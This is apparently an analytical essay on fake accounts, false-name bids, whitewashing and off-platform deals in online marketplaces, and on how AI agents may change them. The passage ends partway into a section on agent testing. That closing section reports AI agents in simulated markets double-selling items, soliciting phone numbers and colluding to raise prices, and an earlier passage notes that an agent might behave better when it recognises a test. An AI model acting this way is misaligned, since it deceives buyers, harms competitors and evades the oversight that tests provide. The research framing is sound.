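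Sources agree that max-flow resists Sybils under one definition but disagree about a second. A function is value-sybilproof if an operator can't use extra accounts to give any of her identities a higher score than she would have had alone. It is rank-sybilproof if she can't use them to move any of her identities past somebody who used to rank above her. Stannat and colleagues describe max-flow as both. Loiseau, following a textbook, lists it as value-sybilproof only, and gives PathRank as an example of a function that is both.

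The textbook version is more convincing. If a competitor receives trust through the freelancer's account, she can withdraw it and lower the competitor's score below hers without raising her own. This is worth doing because buyers usually choose from a ranked list.

Neither definition covers an operator who wants many decent accounts more than one excellent one. Max-flow calculates each account's score separately, so the freelancer can connect fifty accounts to her main one and use the same payment to give each a score of 200. If buyers spread their jobs evenly over sellers with that score, she gets fifty shares. Stannat and colleagues call an attack strongly beneficial when the gain relative to the honest work invested grows without limit as the operator adds accounts. Max-flow allows such attacks. Preventing unlimited gains is more realistic than preventing all gains, so Nasrulin, Ishmaev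 and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, set out to build a system that tolerates Sybils but limits what they earn.

Asymmetric scores also disadvantage honest newcomers. A shop that has never bought anything has no links leading out of it, and a freelancer who has never sold anything has none leading in. Most marketplaces show every visitor the same star ratings, which are simple and help first-time buyers, but Cheng and Friedman proved that such scores are vulnerable to fake identities.

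### More than one person's share

Platforms ration many things per person, including scarce tickets, first-order discounts and votes in disputes. An operator with a second account gets a second share without having to deceive anyone about the quality of a product or service.

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives a small example. A seller sets a price and picks the buyer at random from everyone willing to pay it. If 100 people enter, each has a 1% chance. Someone who enters under ten names holds 10 of the 109 entries, a 9.2% chance. If everyone else then does the same, there are 1,000 entries, and each person is back at 1% but has ten accounts to manage. The lottery is safe against collusion, in the sense that no group of real people can do better by misstating what they would pay. A rule that protects against collusion therefore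 doesn't necessarily protect against fake identities.

Until recently, most people didn't bother to open ten accounts to get one ticket, so limits per person worked fairly well against everyone except professional resellers. If an agent can open the accounts for them, ordinary customers may start to behave like resellers, particularly once they suspect that others are doing it.

When a platform gives each account the same influence, extra accounts multiply the harm a dishonest operator can do. Douceur notes that the more identities each bad operator can present, the fewer bad operators a system can withstand. Suppose a platform lets users vote on disputes, and the votes are reliable as long as no more than 30% of the accounts are dishonest. If 100 operators have one account each, 31 of them must be dishonest to make the votes unreliable. If each dishonest operator has ten accounts, five are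 enough, because they hold 50 of the 145 accounts, or about 34%.

### Starting again with a clean record

An operator can also use a new account to get around a ban. Suppose the freelancer can make $200 by taking a client's money and delivering worthless work. The platform always finds out and closes her account. A new one costs her $5, and she earns $80 less while it builds up reviews than she would have earned under her old name. Starting again costs her $85, so she still gains $115. She can repeat the fraud as soon as clients trust the new account.

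The platform could make this unprofitable by reducing what new accounts can earn. With the $5 fee unchanged, she would have to lose at least $195 of early income. But the platform can't tell her from an honest beginner, so every honest beginner would lose $195 as well. If a thousand of them join, they lose $195,000 in total to deter frauds worth $200 each. Some of that goes to clients through cheaper work, but not necessarily all of it.

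Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a market could avoid putting newcomers at this disadvantage. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, two cheaters get 0 each, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 while the victim gets −1. Each round, a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them. Everybody can see the full history of every name, but any player can drop her name and take a new one for free.

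If names were permanent, players could keep nearly everyone honest with a simple rule: cooperate with everybody except those who broke the rule in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with her. In theory, players could instead agree to stop cooperating for good if anyone ever cheats, which would deter cheating and let newcomers in on equal terms. But a single mistake, lost connection or vandal would then end all cooperation, and in a large market something like this happens almost every round.

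Having newcomers "pay their dues" does work. Established players sometimes cheat a newcomer, who puts up with it and counts as established after one round. A player who drops her name has to go through this again, so the dues need to be just large enough to cancel what she gained by cheating. In a large market where mistakes are rare, established players have to cheat newcomers in a share 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)) of their meetings, where α is the share of players who leave each round. If α is 10%, they have to cheat in about 58% of these meetings.

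This lowers the total payoff, because the newcomer loses 2 (she gets −1 instead of 1) while the player who cheats her gains only 1. If a share α of players leaves each round, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). That is about 0.95 when 10% leave and 0.89 when 20% do, so distrust of newcomers lowers the average payoff more in a market that has many of them.

Friedman and Resnick then proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better, provided that the market is large, mistakes sometimes happen and α is below 0.3. Under any arrangement, established players must expect to do sufficiently better than newcomers, or somebody will cheat and come back under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to give established players part of what newcomers lose. A tedious registration form also discourages name changes, but nobody gains the time that newcomers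 lose.

Dues of this sort were already common when Friedman and Resnick wrote. eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but shipped to established buyers at once. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic over the internet, the trader without a reputation had to send her cards first. eBay carried members' feedback over when they changed their user names, but anyone could get a new email address and register again with no feedback.

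In the model, each player has one name at a time. An operator with several can pay the dues on her next account before she ruins the current one, and agents make this easier. The $80 in the example represents weeks of underpaid work, which leaves a human freelancer less time to earn her normal rate. Copies of an agent can do the low-paid jobs on three new accounts while the original keeps working at full price. If this cut the loss to $20, starting again would cost only $25. The platform would then need much higher dues to deter the operator, and honest beginners who do their own work would bear the full increase.

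Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for names directly. An entry fee isn't wasted, since somebody receives the money, but the same sum matters more to some people than to others. In their example, money matters a hundredth as much to some rich players as it does to the others. The fee has to be at least 100 to outweigh a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating, so a poorer player who expects to earn about 10 in total from the market will stay away. A refundable deposit would burden honest newcomers less, but somebody would have to decide who forfeits it.

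Their preferred solution was a name that each person can get only once. A trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and issues her one certificate per market, without learning which name she will use there. They compare the cryptography to an envelope with carbon paper inside. The user writes her chosen name on a letter, seals it in the envelope, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks her signature, makes sure she hasn't already had a certificate for that market, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which she can then show to anyone in the market.

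In the model, the certificate scheme restores almost full cooperation. Certificates are optional, but everyone gets one because people distrust anyone who trades without one. The scheme would also suit a seller who is hiding from a violent former partner.

Limiting each person to one certificate requires the central authority that Douceur said was necessary, and it requires people not to lend out their identities. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. They may have been too hopeful, since someone who never intends to sell anything on a freelance platform gives up little by letting a stranger use her one certificate for it.

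### Two bidders who are one person

False names can also change prices directly, even in auctions that economists designed so that bidders do best by bidding honestly. The best-known design is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which can sell several goods at once and lets people bid on combinations. It allocates the goods so that their total value to the bidders, according to the bids, is as high as possible. Each winner then pays the amount by which her presence reduces the value the others get. Her own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so she has no reason to misstate what the goods are worth to her, as long as each bidder uses only one name.

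Two goods, A and B, are up for auction. One bidder offers $8 for the pair and has no use for either good alone. A second bidder values each good at $5, so the pair is worth $10 to her. If she bids under one name, she wins both goods and pays $8, which is the value her rival loses because she takes part. Her profit is $2.

Now she bids $5 for A under one name and $5 for B under another. The two names still win, because together they offer $10 against the rival's $8. Each name pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value the other bidders get. Without the first name, the rival would have won the pair, worth $8. With it, the others get $5, because the second name counts as a separate bidder who gets $5 of value from B. The first name therefore pays $3. The second name pays $3 for the same reason, so she gets both goods for $6 instead of $8, and the seller loses $2.

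She could go further and bid $8 under each name. Each name then appears to do no harm, because the others get $8 whether it takes part or not, and she gets both goods for nothing. This is riskier, since she could pay more than $5 for a good if another bidder also wants it. She doesn't run that risk if she knows she faces only the one rival.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction of this kind can always give the goods to the people who value them most and also make honest bidding under one name everyone's best choice. They used a similar example, with payments of 12 and 10, and their argument also works with the numbers above.

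Suppose such an auction exists. Ann wants only A, Ben wants only B, each is willing to pay $5, and the rival offers $8 for the pair. Ann and Ben should win. Ann would still win if A were worth only slightly more than $3 to her, so the auction can't charge her more than about $3. Otherwise, someone with that lower value would lose money by bidding honestly. The same goes for Ben, so together they pay at most about $6. One person who values each good at $5 could pose as both Ann and Ben, so to remove the temptation, the auction must sell her both goods for about $6 under her own name.

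A new bidder values each good at $3.50. The pair is worth $7 to her and $8 to the rival, so the rival should win. But if she claims to value each good at $5, the auction has to give her both for about $6, and she makes about $1 by lying.

The problem arises when goods are worth more together than apart, as they are to the rival. If he wanted only one of the two goods and valued either at $4, our bidder would lose by splitting her bid. She would pay $4 for each good under two names, or $8 in all, instead of $4 for the pair under one name. Yokoo and colleagues show that a VCG auction is safe against false names when the goods are substitutes in a certain technical sense. Identical items meet this condition when no bidder values an extra one more than the last.

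For other cases, researchers have designed auctions that resist false names but may sometimes fail to give the goods to the bidders who value them most. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents one that did better in simulations than always selling everything as a single bundle. *False-name bidding in first-price combinatorial auctions with incomplete information* (Iwasaki, Katsuragi and Yokoo) mentions several more.

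False-name bidding by buyers matters little on a site that auctions one item at a time. If the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, a buyer's extra name can only raise the price she pays. The seller can gain from a false name, though. If the two real bids are $100 and $60, a fake bid of $95 raises the price from $60 to $95, which is why eBay forbids members to bid on their own items. False names used by buyers would become a practical worry if marketplaces began to auction bundles, and agents could make bundle auctions more attractive by doing the tedious work of valuing every combination of items.

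### One cheat behind many used-car sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) combines several of these gains in a simulated market. Twelve AI sellers and twelve AI buyers traded used cars for 50 rounds. Each car's condition was poor, fair, good or mint. The seller knew the condition and wrote a description, but the buyer learned the condition only after paying. In each round, a buyer saw up to five listings, each with the description, the price and the seller's reputation, and could buy at most one car. After a purchase, the buyer could vote the seller up or down according to how well the description matched the car. A seller's reputation was the share of upvotes among its last ten votes.

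One deceptive operator controlled K of the twelve sellers. Each of its identities sold only poor cars and advertised them as something better, in one of five writing styles so that the listings didn't sound alike. Whenever an identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the program replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8. Because the experimenters scripted the deception, the results measure how much harm such an operator does and how well buyers spot its cars, but not whether a model would choose to run a fraud like this.

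Karten and colleagues gave the operator 0, 3, 6 or 9 fraudulent identities and ran each setting three times. The sellers were always Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. With three fraudulent identities, the operator took less than 5% of the market's revenue whichever model was buying. With nine, it took between 10% and 17%, and the Claude and GPT buyers let more fraudulent sales through than the Gemini buyers.

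These shares are small next to the operator's share of the sellers, which was three quarters at K = 9, so buyers avoided most of the bad cars. But a buyer who paid $30,000 for a poor car, believing it was good, lost $25,000, because the car was worth only $5,000 to them. Honest trade also suffered, as buyers went from making about ten bids per round at K = 3 to about six at K = 9. Karten and colleagues attribute this drop to buyers passing on suspicious listings, although there were also fewer cars worth buying with only three honest sellers left.

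Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while those of the fraudulent identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The buyers could have done better if they had used this difference systematically.

Part of the problem is that a new identity is free and starts at 0.8, close to an honest veteran and far above the identity it replaces. Friedman and Resnick's theory predicts that whitewashing will thrive when newcomers face almost no initial disadvantage. If new sellers started at 0.3, the operator would gain very little by replacing an identity, but honest new sellers would start at 0.3 too.

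Karten and colleagues tried to improve the buyers in two ways. They first gave the buyers a more sceptical prompt, with the usual price range for each quality of car, a warning that some sellers misrepresent their cars, and an instruction to pass if nothing offered good value. With Gemini buyers and K = 6, this cut the operator's share of revenue to roughly 70% of its previous level. Trade volume held up, and the buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

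They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for detecting fraudulent sellers, for getting good value and for the health of the market. The trained buyer detected 92% of the fraudulent sellers, even as K rose from 3 to about 7 during training. But the model had detected 88% before training, so training added only four percentage points. These runs lasted 40 rounds and put one trained buyer among eleven ordinary ones, so the 92% can't be compared with the revenue shares from the main experiment.

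A buyer that turns down most of what it sees can also reach a high detection rate more easily. During training, this one bought honest cars at a rate of only 17% to 33%. Karten and colleagues call it cautious and note that it kept trading. If every buyer behaved like this, honest sellers would lose many sales and so bear much of the cost of the fraud.

"Detection" here means recognising a bad offer. Buyers saw anonymous sellers and couldn't find out that one operator ran six of them, but they didn't need to know this to recognise a bad offer. Six unrelated cheats with the same instructions would have looked the same to them. The operator could also replace worn-out identities throughout the experiment, so the results don't show how much it gained from whitewashing and how much from having many sellers at once.

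The operator didn't adapt, either. It kept selling only poor cars, so its accounts' reputations sank. A more patient operator could sell honestly through most of its accounts and cheat through one at a time, and a buyer who judges each offer on its merits would have much less evidence to judge by.

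## How deals leave the platform and how they are found

### When leaving pays

A buyer and seller who met on a platform gain by settling elsewhere if the fee they save is larger than the value of the protection they lose plus the cost of arranging the deal. These are totals for the pair, since the two can divide the gain between them.

On the $1,000 checkout job, F is $100. Suppose that escrow, dispute handling and the review are worth $60 to the shop and the freelancer together, and that arranging the deal themselves takes $50 worth of their time. They have to raise the idea, agree on a price and a way to pay, and settle what happens if the page doesn't work. Leaving would cost them $110 and save $100, so they stay. If their agents can arrange the deal for $5, leaving costs $65 and the pair is $35 better off.

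Lowering the cost of arranging an off-platform deal matters most for small jobs. If the platform's protection is always worth 6% of the price and its fee is 10%, the pair gains 4% of the price by leaving, minus the cost of arranging the deal. If arranging it costs $50, only jobs above $1,250 are worth taking elsewhere. If it costs $5, every job above $125 is. That drop would put nearly all the business of a platform whose typical job costs a few hundred dollars at risk, when little of it was before.

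Many real platforms charge more than 10%. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Renter and Property Owner Meet on Airbnb* lists fees of 25% for Uber, about 17% for Airbnb (3% from hosts and 14% from guests), and 15% for Upwork, split between freelancer and client.

The rule holds only if the pair counts P properly. An agent whose only instruction is to spend as little as possible might not, because the price includes the $100 but not the $60. It could then leave the platform when staying would have been better for its owner. The rule also leaves out the risk of punishment, which makes leaving less attractive only if the platform can find out about the deal.

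### Why some buyers leave and others stay

*Marketplace Leakage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2024) models a market in which buyers differ in how inconvenient they find buying directly. The seller offers a lower price outside the platform, and buyers who don't much mind the inconvenience accept it. The platform limits its fee in response, which reduces leakage but doesn't end it, according to the summary in *Platform Disintermediation with Repeated Transactions* (Enache and Rhodes, 2025).

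A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A freelancer sells the same $1,000 job to many clients. Dealing directly is an inconvenience that clients value at between $0 and $80, spread evenly across that range. If the platform's fee is $100, her best discount for dealing directly is $50, since a larger one would attract more clients but leave her too little of the fee. The 62.5% of clients who value the inconvenience at less than $50 leave, and the platform earns an average of $37.50 per introduction. If the platform cuts the fee to $80, she offers $40 off, half the clients leave, and the platform earns an average of $40, the most it can. It would have to charge nothing to keep every client.

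Now suppose agents halve the inconvenience for every client. The platform's best fee falls to $40 and its earnings fall to $20 per introduction, but half the clients still leave. In this example, the leakage rate alone would not show that agents had any effect.

Hagiu and Wright compare six things a platform can do besides adjusting its fee. It can invest in benefits that users get only by paying on the platform, such as insurance. In the example, a benefit worth $20 to every client would cut the share who leave at an $80 fee from 50% to 37.5% and raise the platform's earnings from $40 to $50 per introduction, before the cost of providing it. The platform can also limit communication, for instance by hiding phone numbers until the client has paid. This makes a direct deal harder to arrange, but also makes it harder for the client to judge whether she wants to hire the freelancer.

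A platform can charge a referral fee for the introduction instead of the sale. The buyer and seller can't avoid this fee by paying elsewhere, but it also applies to introductions that lead to no sale. Where the law still allows it, a platform can also use a price-parity clause, which forbids the seller to offer a lower price off the platform.

The two remaining responses change the seller's incentives. The platform can show clients several competing freelancers, so that a freelancer who raises her platform price to make her direct price look like a bargain will lose work to the others. It can also hide sellers who take too many clients elsewhere, so that a seller has to weigh the fees she saves against the introductions she'll lose. To do this, the platform must first work out which sellers are taking clients elsewhere.

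Ratings help attract people to a platform, but sellers can also use them to judge which buyers are safe to deal with directly. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model by Shreyas Sekar and Auyon Siddiq in which better information about users raises the platform's revenue only up to a point. After that, the platform loses more from deals moving elsewhere than it gains from extra trade. Sekar and Siddiq advise raising the commission at that point, because the users who remain are the ones who value the platform most. Enache and Rhodes mention another model, by Casner (2025), in which a platform deliberately keeps some poor sellers and promises refunds to buyers who encounter one. This makes dealing directly riskier, because buyers might get a bad seller and only the platform gives refunds.

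### When the same people trade again

Hagiu and Wright study single purchases, while Enache and Rhodes study buyers who may want to buy a second time from the same seller, as students do with language tutors. The first lesson has to take place on the platform because student and tutor can't meet otherwise. For the second, the student stays on the platform if its price exceeds the tutor's cost of giving the lesson by no more than she values the platform's conveniences, such as scheduling and escrow.

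The platform therefore charges more for the first lesson and less for the second. If all students are alike, this "front-loading" lets the platform earn as much as it would if nobody could leave.

The platform can even gain from students being able to leave if they differ in how much they value its conveniences. Enache and Rhodes give an example, restated here in dollars. A lesson is worth $100 to the student and costs the tutor $25, and the value of the conveniences is spread evenly across students from $0 to $100 per lesson. If nobody can leave, the platform does best by charging $225 for two lessons. The eighth of students who value the conveniences least don't buy, and the platform makes about $153 per student. If students can leave, it charges $175 for the first lesson and $75 for the second. Everyone takes the first lesson, half of them take the second directly from the tutor for $25,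 and the platform makes $175 per student.

A student who values the conveniences at $80 takes both lessons on the platform whether or not students can leave, but pays $250 instead of $225 when they can. A student who values them at $10 used to stay away and is now $10 better off. On average, a student's gain falls from about $77 to $62.50. When nobody could leave, the platform had to keep its total price low enough for students who cared little about the conveniences. Now those students leave after one lesson, and the platform can charge the others more for the second.

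The result reverses if students differ in how many lessons they want. Suppose everyone values the conveniences at $20, and half the students want only one lesson. If nobody can leave, the platform charges $120 per lesson and makes $142.50 per student. If students can leave, it can charge at most $45 for a second lesson. It could recover the loss by charging $195 for the first, but then the students who want only one would refuse. So it keeps the price of the first lesson at $120 and makes $105 per student, and each student who takes two lessons saves $75.

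Enache and Rhodes point out that their first case conflicts with policies such as the Digital Markets Act, which aim to make direct deals easier. But the platform in their model has no competitors. A real platform that charged $175 for an introduction and a lesson would probably lose students to a cheaper site, particularly if the students' agents compared several sites. Real platforms have front-loaded their fees, though. From 2016 to 2023, Upwork took 20% of the first $500 a freelancer billed to a client, 10% up to $10,000 and 5% after that.

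### What researchers have measured

Off-platform deals don't appear in the platform's records, so researchers have had to infer them from shorter jobs, suspicious words, or the movements of phones and trucks.

Gu and Zhu (2018), in *Trust and Disintermediation*, ran a randomised trial on a large freelance marketplace, which they registered as running from 13 February to 10 March 2015. The platform showed some clients the freelancers' past satisfaction scores. These clients became more likely to hire good freelancers, but once trust was high enough, more of the work also left the platform, which offset the extra revenue. Enache and Rhodes report that the good freelancers worked 13% fewer hours on the site. The scores probably caused the drop, because assignment was random. The missing hours may not all have moved elsewhere, since a good freelancer might also finish sooner.

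*Technology and Disintermediation in Online Marketplaces* (Gu, 2024) comes closest to testing whether fewer deals leave a platform when they become harder to arrange. In October 2017 the Chinese government removed Skype from app stores in mainland China without warning. Freelancers there had used it to talk to American clients outside the marketplace's message system, and the government had already blocked most of the alternatives. According to Gu's 2021 draft, she matched 862 mainland freelancers with 862 similar ones in Hong Kong, Macau, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, and compared 7,538 of their jobs before and after the block. Signs of deals leaving the platform fell by around 18%, and hours and payments per job on the platform each rose by roughly 30%.

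The effect was larger for jobs that needed a lot of communication, and larger for personal clients than for businesses. In the draft, Gu attributes the effect mainly to a change in who kept working on the site, so the block may have kept some freelancers there without changing the habits of the rest. Still, if removing a convenient channel reduces leakage, agents that make outside contact easier should increase it, though no field study has yet measured by how much.

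Leakage seems to be worse where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Zhou, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Platform Exploitation*, used data from a Chinese home healthcare platform to study contractors who take customers off service apps to avoid the fee. Enache and Rhodes report that leakage there was more severe among clients and workers who dealt with each other more often. They also cite an estimate by Karacaoglu, Li and Stamatopoulos (2022) that a European cleaning platform would have hosted 24% more cleanings without leakage. That would mean about 19% of all the cleanings had moved elsewhere.

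*Disintermediation and Its Mitigation in Online Two-sided Platforms* (Lin, Nian and Foutz, 2022) compared Airbnb bookings with location data from mobile phones and estimated leakage of 5.4% in Austin, Texas, in the summer of 2019. Airbnb's instant-booking option, which lets a guest book without first writing to the host, reduced leakage by 9%. If that is a proportional reduction, it would bring 5.4% down to about 4.9%. The 5.4% estimate covers one city in one season, though people often cite it for Airbnb as a whole. A phone that spends the night in a rented house could also belong to a relative of the owner rather than a paying guest.

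### A commission on truck deliveries

The most direct evidence comes from *Platform Leakage* (Xie and Zhu, 2022). Zhu worked at Lalamove, an app that matches customers with drivers of vans and trucks. In 2019 the company introduced a 15% commission at different times in 33 Chinese cities, but only for drivers on the free plan. Drivers with a monthly subscription of ¥399 to ¥799 (about $60 to $120) still paid no commission, so they served as a comparison group.

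The detected leakage rate rose from 3.92% to 7.87% among drivers who now paid the commission, but barely changed among subscribers. Xie and Zhu also compared each city with a mix of cities where the rules had not changed, weighted to match its earlier leakage rate, and again found an average rise of about four percentage points. In a sample of 1,971 drivers, two-thirds took at least one job off the platform within 137 days.

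Xie and Zhu estimated the terms of the leave-or-stay rule. For an ordinary delivery within a city, losing the platform's protection and arranging a direct deal cost the driver and customer a combined ¥21.60 or so (a little over $3), including about ¥6 for the loss of escrow. The average commission was only ¥16.50, which helps explain why most deliveries stayed on the platform. Drivers gave customers roughly half of the commission they saved, although customers paid no fee.

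Once drivers paid a commission, expensive jobs left the platform more often than cheap ones, because the commission grew with the price. Customers who sent someone along to watch their goods were more likely to deal directly with drivers, because they needed the app's tracking less. Furniture moves left the platform much less often, perhaps because furniture breaks and people want someone to settle the dispute.

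Deliveries booked in advance also leaked more than urgent ones, which Xie and Zhu attribute to the extra time for haggling. They suggest that platforms assign drivers at the last minute, but this may not work against agents, which can haggle in seconds. In a later version of *Platform Leakage*, letting users negotiate prices increased leakage only when both sides had cut out the platform before. People gain that experience one deal at a time, but a vendor could give it to all its customers' agents in a single update.

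Chintagunta, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Seller Response to Buyer-initiated Disintermediation*, found that sellers were less sensitive to money. They hired people to pose as buyers on a service platform and ask sellers to deal directly. They varied how much commission the seller would save and whether the platform could monitor the conversation. On average, 51.7% of sellers were willing to deal directly. More than 40% were willing even when the platform could monitor the conversation, and moving to an unmonitored channel raised the share by up to 21.3 percentage points. Larger savings made no significant difference on average, because they made some sellers more willing and others less willing, possibly because those sellers became suspicious.

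The 51.7% is the share of sellers who agree to deal off the platform when a buyer asks. Few deals will leave if few buyers ask, and people can find asking awkward. Awkwardness wouldn't stop an AI agent from asking, so agents could turn much of the sellers' willingness into off-platform deals.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Xie and Zhu give a far higher figure, writing that about 90% of the transactions started on one freelance marketplace take place offline. They cite a Harvard Business School teaching case by Feng Zhu, Weiru Chen and Shirley Sun (2018) about ZBJ, a Chinese site for design, marketing and other business services. Gu's draft cites the same case and adds that the figure comes from a survey.

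Both citations give the 90% as a share of transactions, but neither includes who was surveyed or how many people replied. Xie and Zhu write that the transactions are conducted offline, while Gu writes that they involve disintermediation, which could include jobs that clients paid for partly on the site. The share of money that left the site could also have been much lower than 90% if the largest jobs stayed.

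A high leakage rate at ZBJ is still believable. Its founder told CEIBS (2017), a business school in Shanghai, that the site "plays the role of cupid", and clients and freelancers have little reason to keep paying a matchmaker after they meet. ZBJ used to take a 20% commission and later abolished it, according to the Chinese teaching case *Crowdsourcing Service Platform ZBJ.COM*. The 90% figure is best read as a rough indication that leakage was severe on one site with a high fee. It is weak evidence about other freelance sites, and weaker still about marketplaces in general.

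### Finding deals that happened elsewhere

Platforms most commonly look for off-platform deals in users' messages. On the marketplace Gu studied, software gives suspicious words different weights, adds up the weights in each message, and gives the job the score of its highest-scoring message. If the name of an outside chat app counts for 3 and "avoid the fee" for 4, a message with both scores 7, and harmless messages around it don't lower the job's score. Using the highest score makes sense because people usually bring up leaving the platform in only a sentence or two. Of the 7,538 jobs, 2,016 had a score above zero.

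That doesn't mean that 2,016 jobs left the platform. A freelancer who writes "I can't take payment outside the site" may get a high score for obeying the rules, and a scammer's message looks much like an honest offer to split the fee. The software also misses anything people say off the platform. Agents will make fixed word lists less useful because they can phrase the same offer in many ways, even when they aren't trying to hide it. A language model that reads for meaning should do better, but it would have to read everyone's messages, including those of the large majority who have done nothing wrong. Airbnb takes a narrower approach and automatically replaces phone numbers and email addresses with a note that it has hidden them.

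Platforms can also look for pairs who exchange messages, cancel the order and never book a replacement, since they may have made a private deal. This requires no new data, but most cancellations have other causes. Among drivers who had to pay Lalamove's new commission, 28.5% of orders were cancelled, but Xie and Zhu detected leakage in only 7.9% of orders. If their method caught every case, a platform that treated every cancellation as a private deal would be wrong about 70% of the time.

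Patterns across many orders are more informative. One cancellation is weak evidence against a driver, but if customers cancel three times as often after speaking to him as after speaking to other drivers, the platform has reason to look more closely. Freelance work is harder to judge this way because nobody needs to cancel anything. The shop could pay for a small first job on the platform, leave a good review, and do the rest elsewhere, and the platform would see only a satisfied client who didn't come back.

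Xie and Zhu used location data to tell private deals from ordinary cancellations. Their program flags a cancelled delivery if the driver still passed both the pickup point and the destination around the agreed time, and the customer didn't complete a similar delivery through the app. Its results agreed well with those of people who checked cases by hand. It can't catch a driver who turns off his phone, and it doesn't work for jobs delivered online, such as a checkout page.

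This method also intrudes on privacy more than the others so far. To recognise a private deal, the company has to know where drivers go when they are not working for it, so it tracks drivers who never break the rule just as closely. The Airbnb study shows that phone-location data can reveal even more, including where people sleep, whether or not they have an Airbnb account. A researcher who uses such data to publish one percentage for a city does much less harm than a platform that uses it to accuse individual hosts.

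Platforms can avoid mass surveillance by using test purchases, in which someone poses as a buyer and suggests a direct deal, as Chintagunta and colleagues did. Each test involves only the tester and one seller, although it deceives the seller and wastes some of her time. But tests also catch sellers who would accept such an offer, some of whom might never have made or received one otherwise. It is fairer to use the results to estimate how common the problem is, or to decide where to look, than to close accounts.

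Tests become more useful when the seller is an agent. Thousands of people may use the same product, so a few hundred test conversations could show whether it tends to propose or accept outside payment. They would be particularly good at finding evasion that the vendor built in. They would not reveal an individual owner's instructions to her agent, and an agent that recognised the test might behave better than usual.

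The platform could answer both questions from the agent's own logs. A complete log would contain the owner's instructions, every message on every channel and each payment. It would show whether the shop's owner ordered the direct deal or the agent came up with it while seeking a lower price. But the log belongs to the owner or the vendor, and either has little reason to hand over evidence against themselves and could delete entries first. Even an unaltered log covers only one agent, and it would not include a payment that the owners made by hand after the agents had finished talking.

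Logs also contain far more than the platform needs. The shop's log would show that the shop was willing to pay $1,000, which the platform could use when it next sets its fees. It might also include the owner's emails and her purchases from competitors. It would be more acceptable for an independent auditor to check one question, such as whether the agent paid anyone it had met on the platform, and give the platform only the answer. Somebody would still have to make sure that the log is complete.

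### Whether agents make the middleman unnecessary

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because finding trading partners, bargaining and writing contracts in a market is costly. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI agents. They expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting much cheaper, and possibly also checking identities and enforcing agreements. Rothschild and colleagues go further, concluding that agents could in principle remove the need for platforms between buyers and sellers.

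In the leave-or-stay rule, the argument is strong for A and weaker for P. An agent can draft a contract and send an invoice for almost nothing. It can't by itself make a freelancer refund a client, or know how she treated her last twenty clients if nobody recorded it. Someone has to hold the money, keep the records and decide disputes, though this could be a cheaper specialist instead of the marketplace.

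Xie and Zhu estimate that leaving the platform cost a pair ¥21.60, of which about ¥15.60 was for things other than escrow. If agents cut that ¥15.60 by a third, the total would fall below the average commission of ¥16.50, and an average delivery on which the driver pays commission would be worth taking off the platform. But the ¥15.60 includes the risk of damage or theft as well as the trouble of haggling, and agents would reduce the haggling much more easily than the risk.

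Agents may also create new work for intermediaries. Shahidi and colleagues warn of congestion. When applying for a job takes no effort, every freelancer's agent can apply for every job, and the shop's agent has to choose among thousands of polished bids. Records of past work then become more valuable. Each pair that leaves the platform relies on earlier clients' reviews without adding one, so if most pairs did this, later clients would know much less about whom to trust.

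Platforms could still survive on other income. ZBJ dropped its commission and turned to data and other services. Homejoy, a home-cleaning platform, went out of business, and people give leakage as one of the reasons, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Rothschild and colleagues think the remaining intermediaries might have to compete harder and earn less, because agents can easily switch between them. A lower fee would also give the shop and the freelancer a reason to stay. At 6%, they would save $60 by leaving, but they would lose protection worth $60 and their agents would spend $5 arranging the deal.

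Rothschild and colleagues also expect agents to bring more one-off purchases and fewer lasting relationships, since an agent can look for a new supplier every time. That would help platforms, because clients would need an introduction to each new supplier. Clients in long relationships could still have reason to leave. After two years of good work from the same freelancer, the shop might value the platform's protection at $10 instead of $60, and then even a 2% fee on a $1,000 job, which is $20, would make leaving worthwhile.

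## Whether AI agents break marketplace rules in tests and in use

In simulated markets, AI agents have promised one item to several buyers, asked strangers for their phone numbers and agreed with competitors to raise prices. It is less clear whether they would open accounts under false names or take a deal off a platform to avoid its fee, because the main market tests don't let agents open a second account and don't charge fees. Incidents on live sites provide some evidence, though most of those sites aren't marketplaces.

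### A simulated second-hand market

BazaarBench, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, imitates a site like Craigslist or Facebook Marketplace. Each of its 100 agents gets a persona, a few items from a public sample of eBay listings, something to look for, and limits on the prices it may pay or accept. Every two simulated hours, the program selects roughly 70 agents, and each can take any of 31 kinds of action, such as searching, messaging a seller, making an offer or scheduling a meetup. Accepting an offer doesn't reserve the item, so sellers must track what they have already promised.

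Wang and colleagues ran three of these markets for 30 days. GPT-5.5 controlled every agent in the first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the second and GPT-5.4-mini in the third. For the extra week, they copied each market and gave the same 20 accounts in each copy to one of five models, while the original model kept controlling the other 80. They tested every combination of market, model and three sets of instructions, for a total of 45 seven-day runs.

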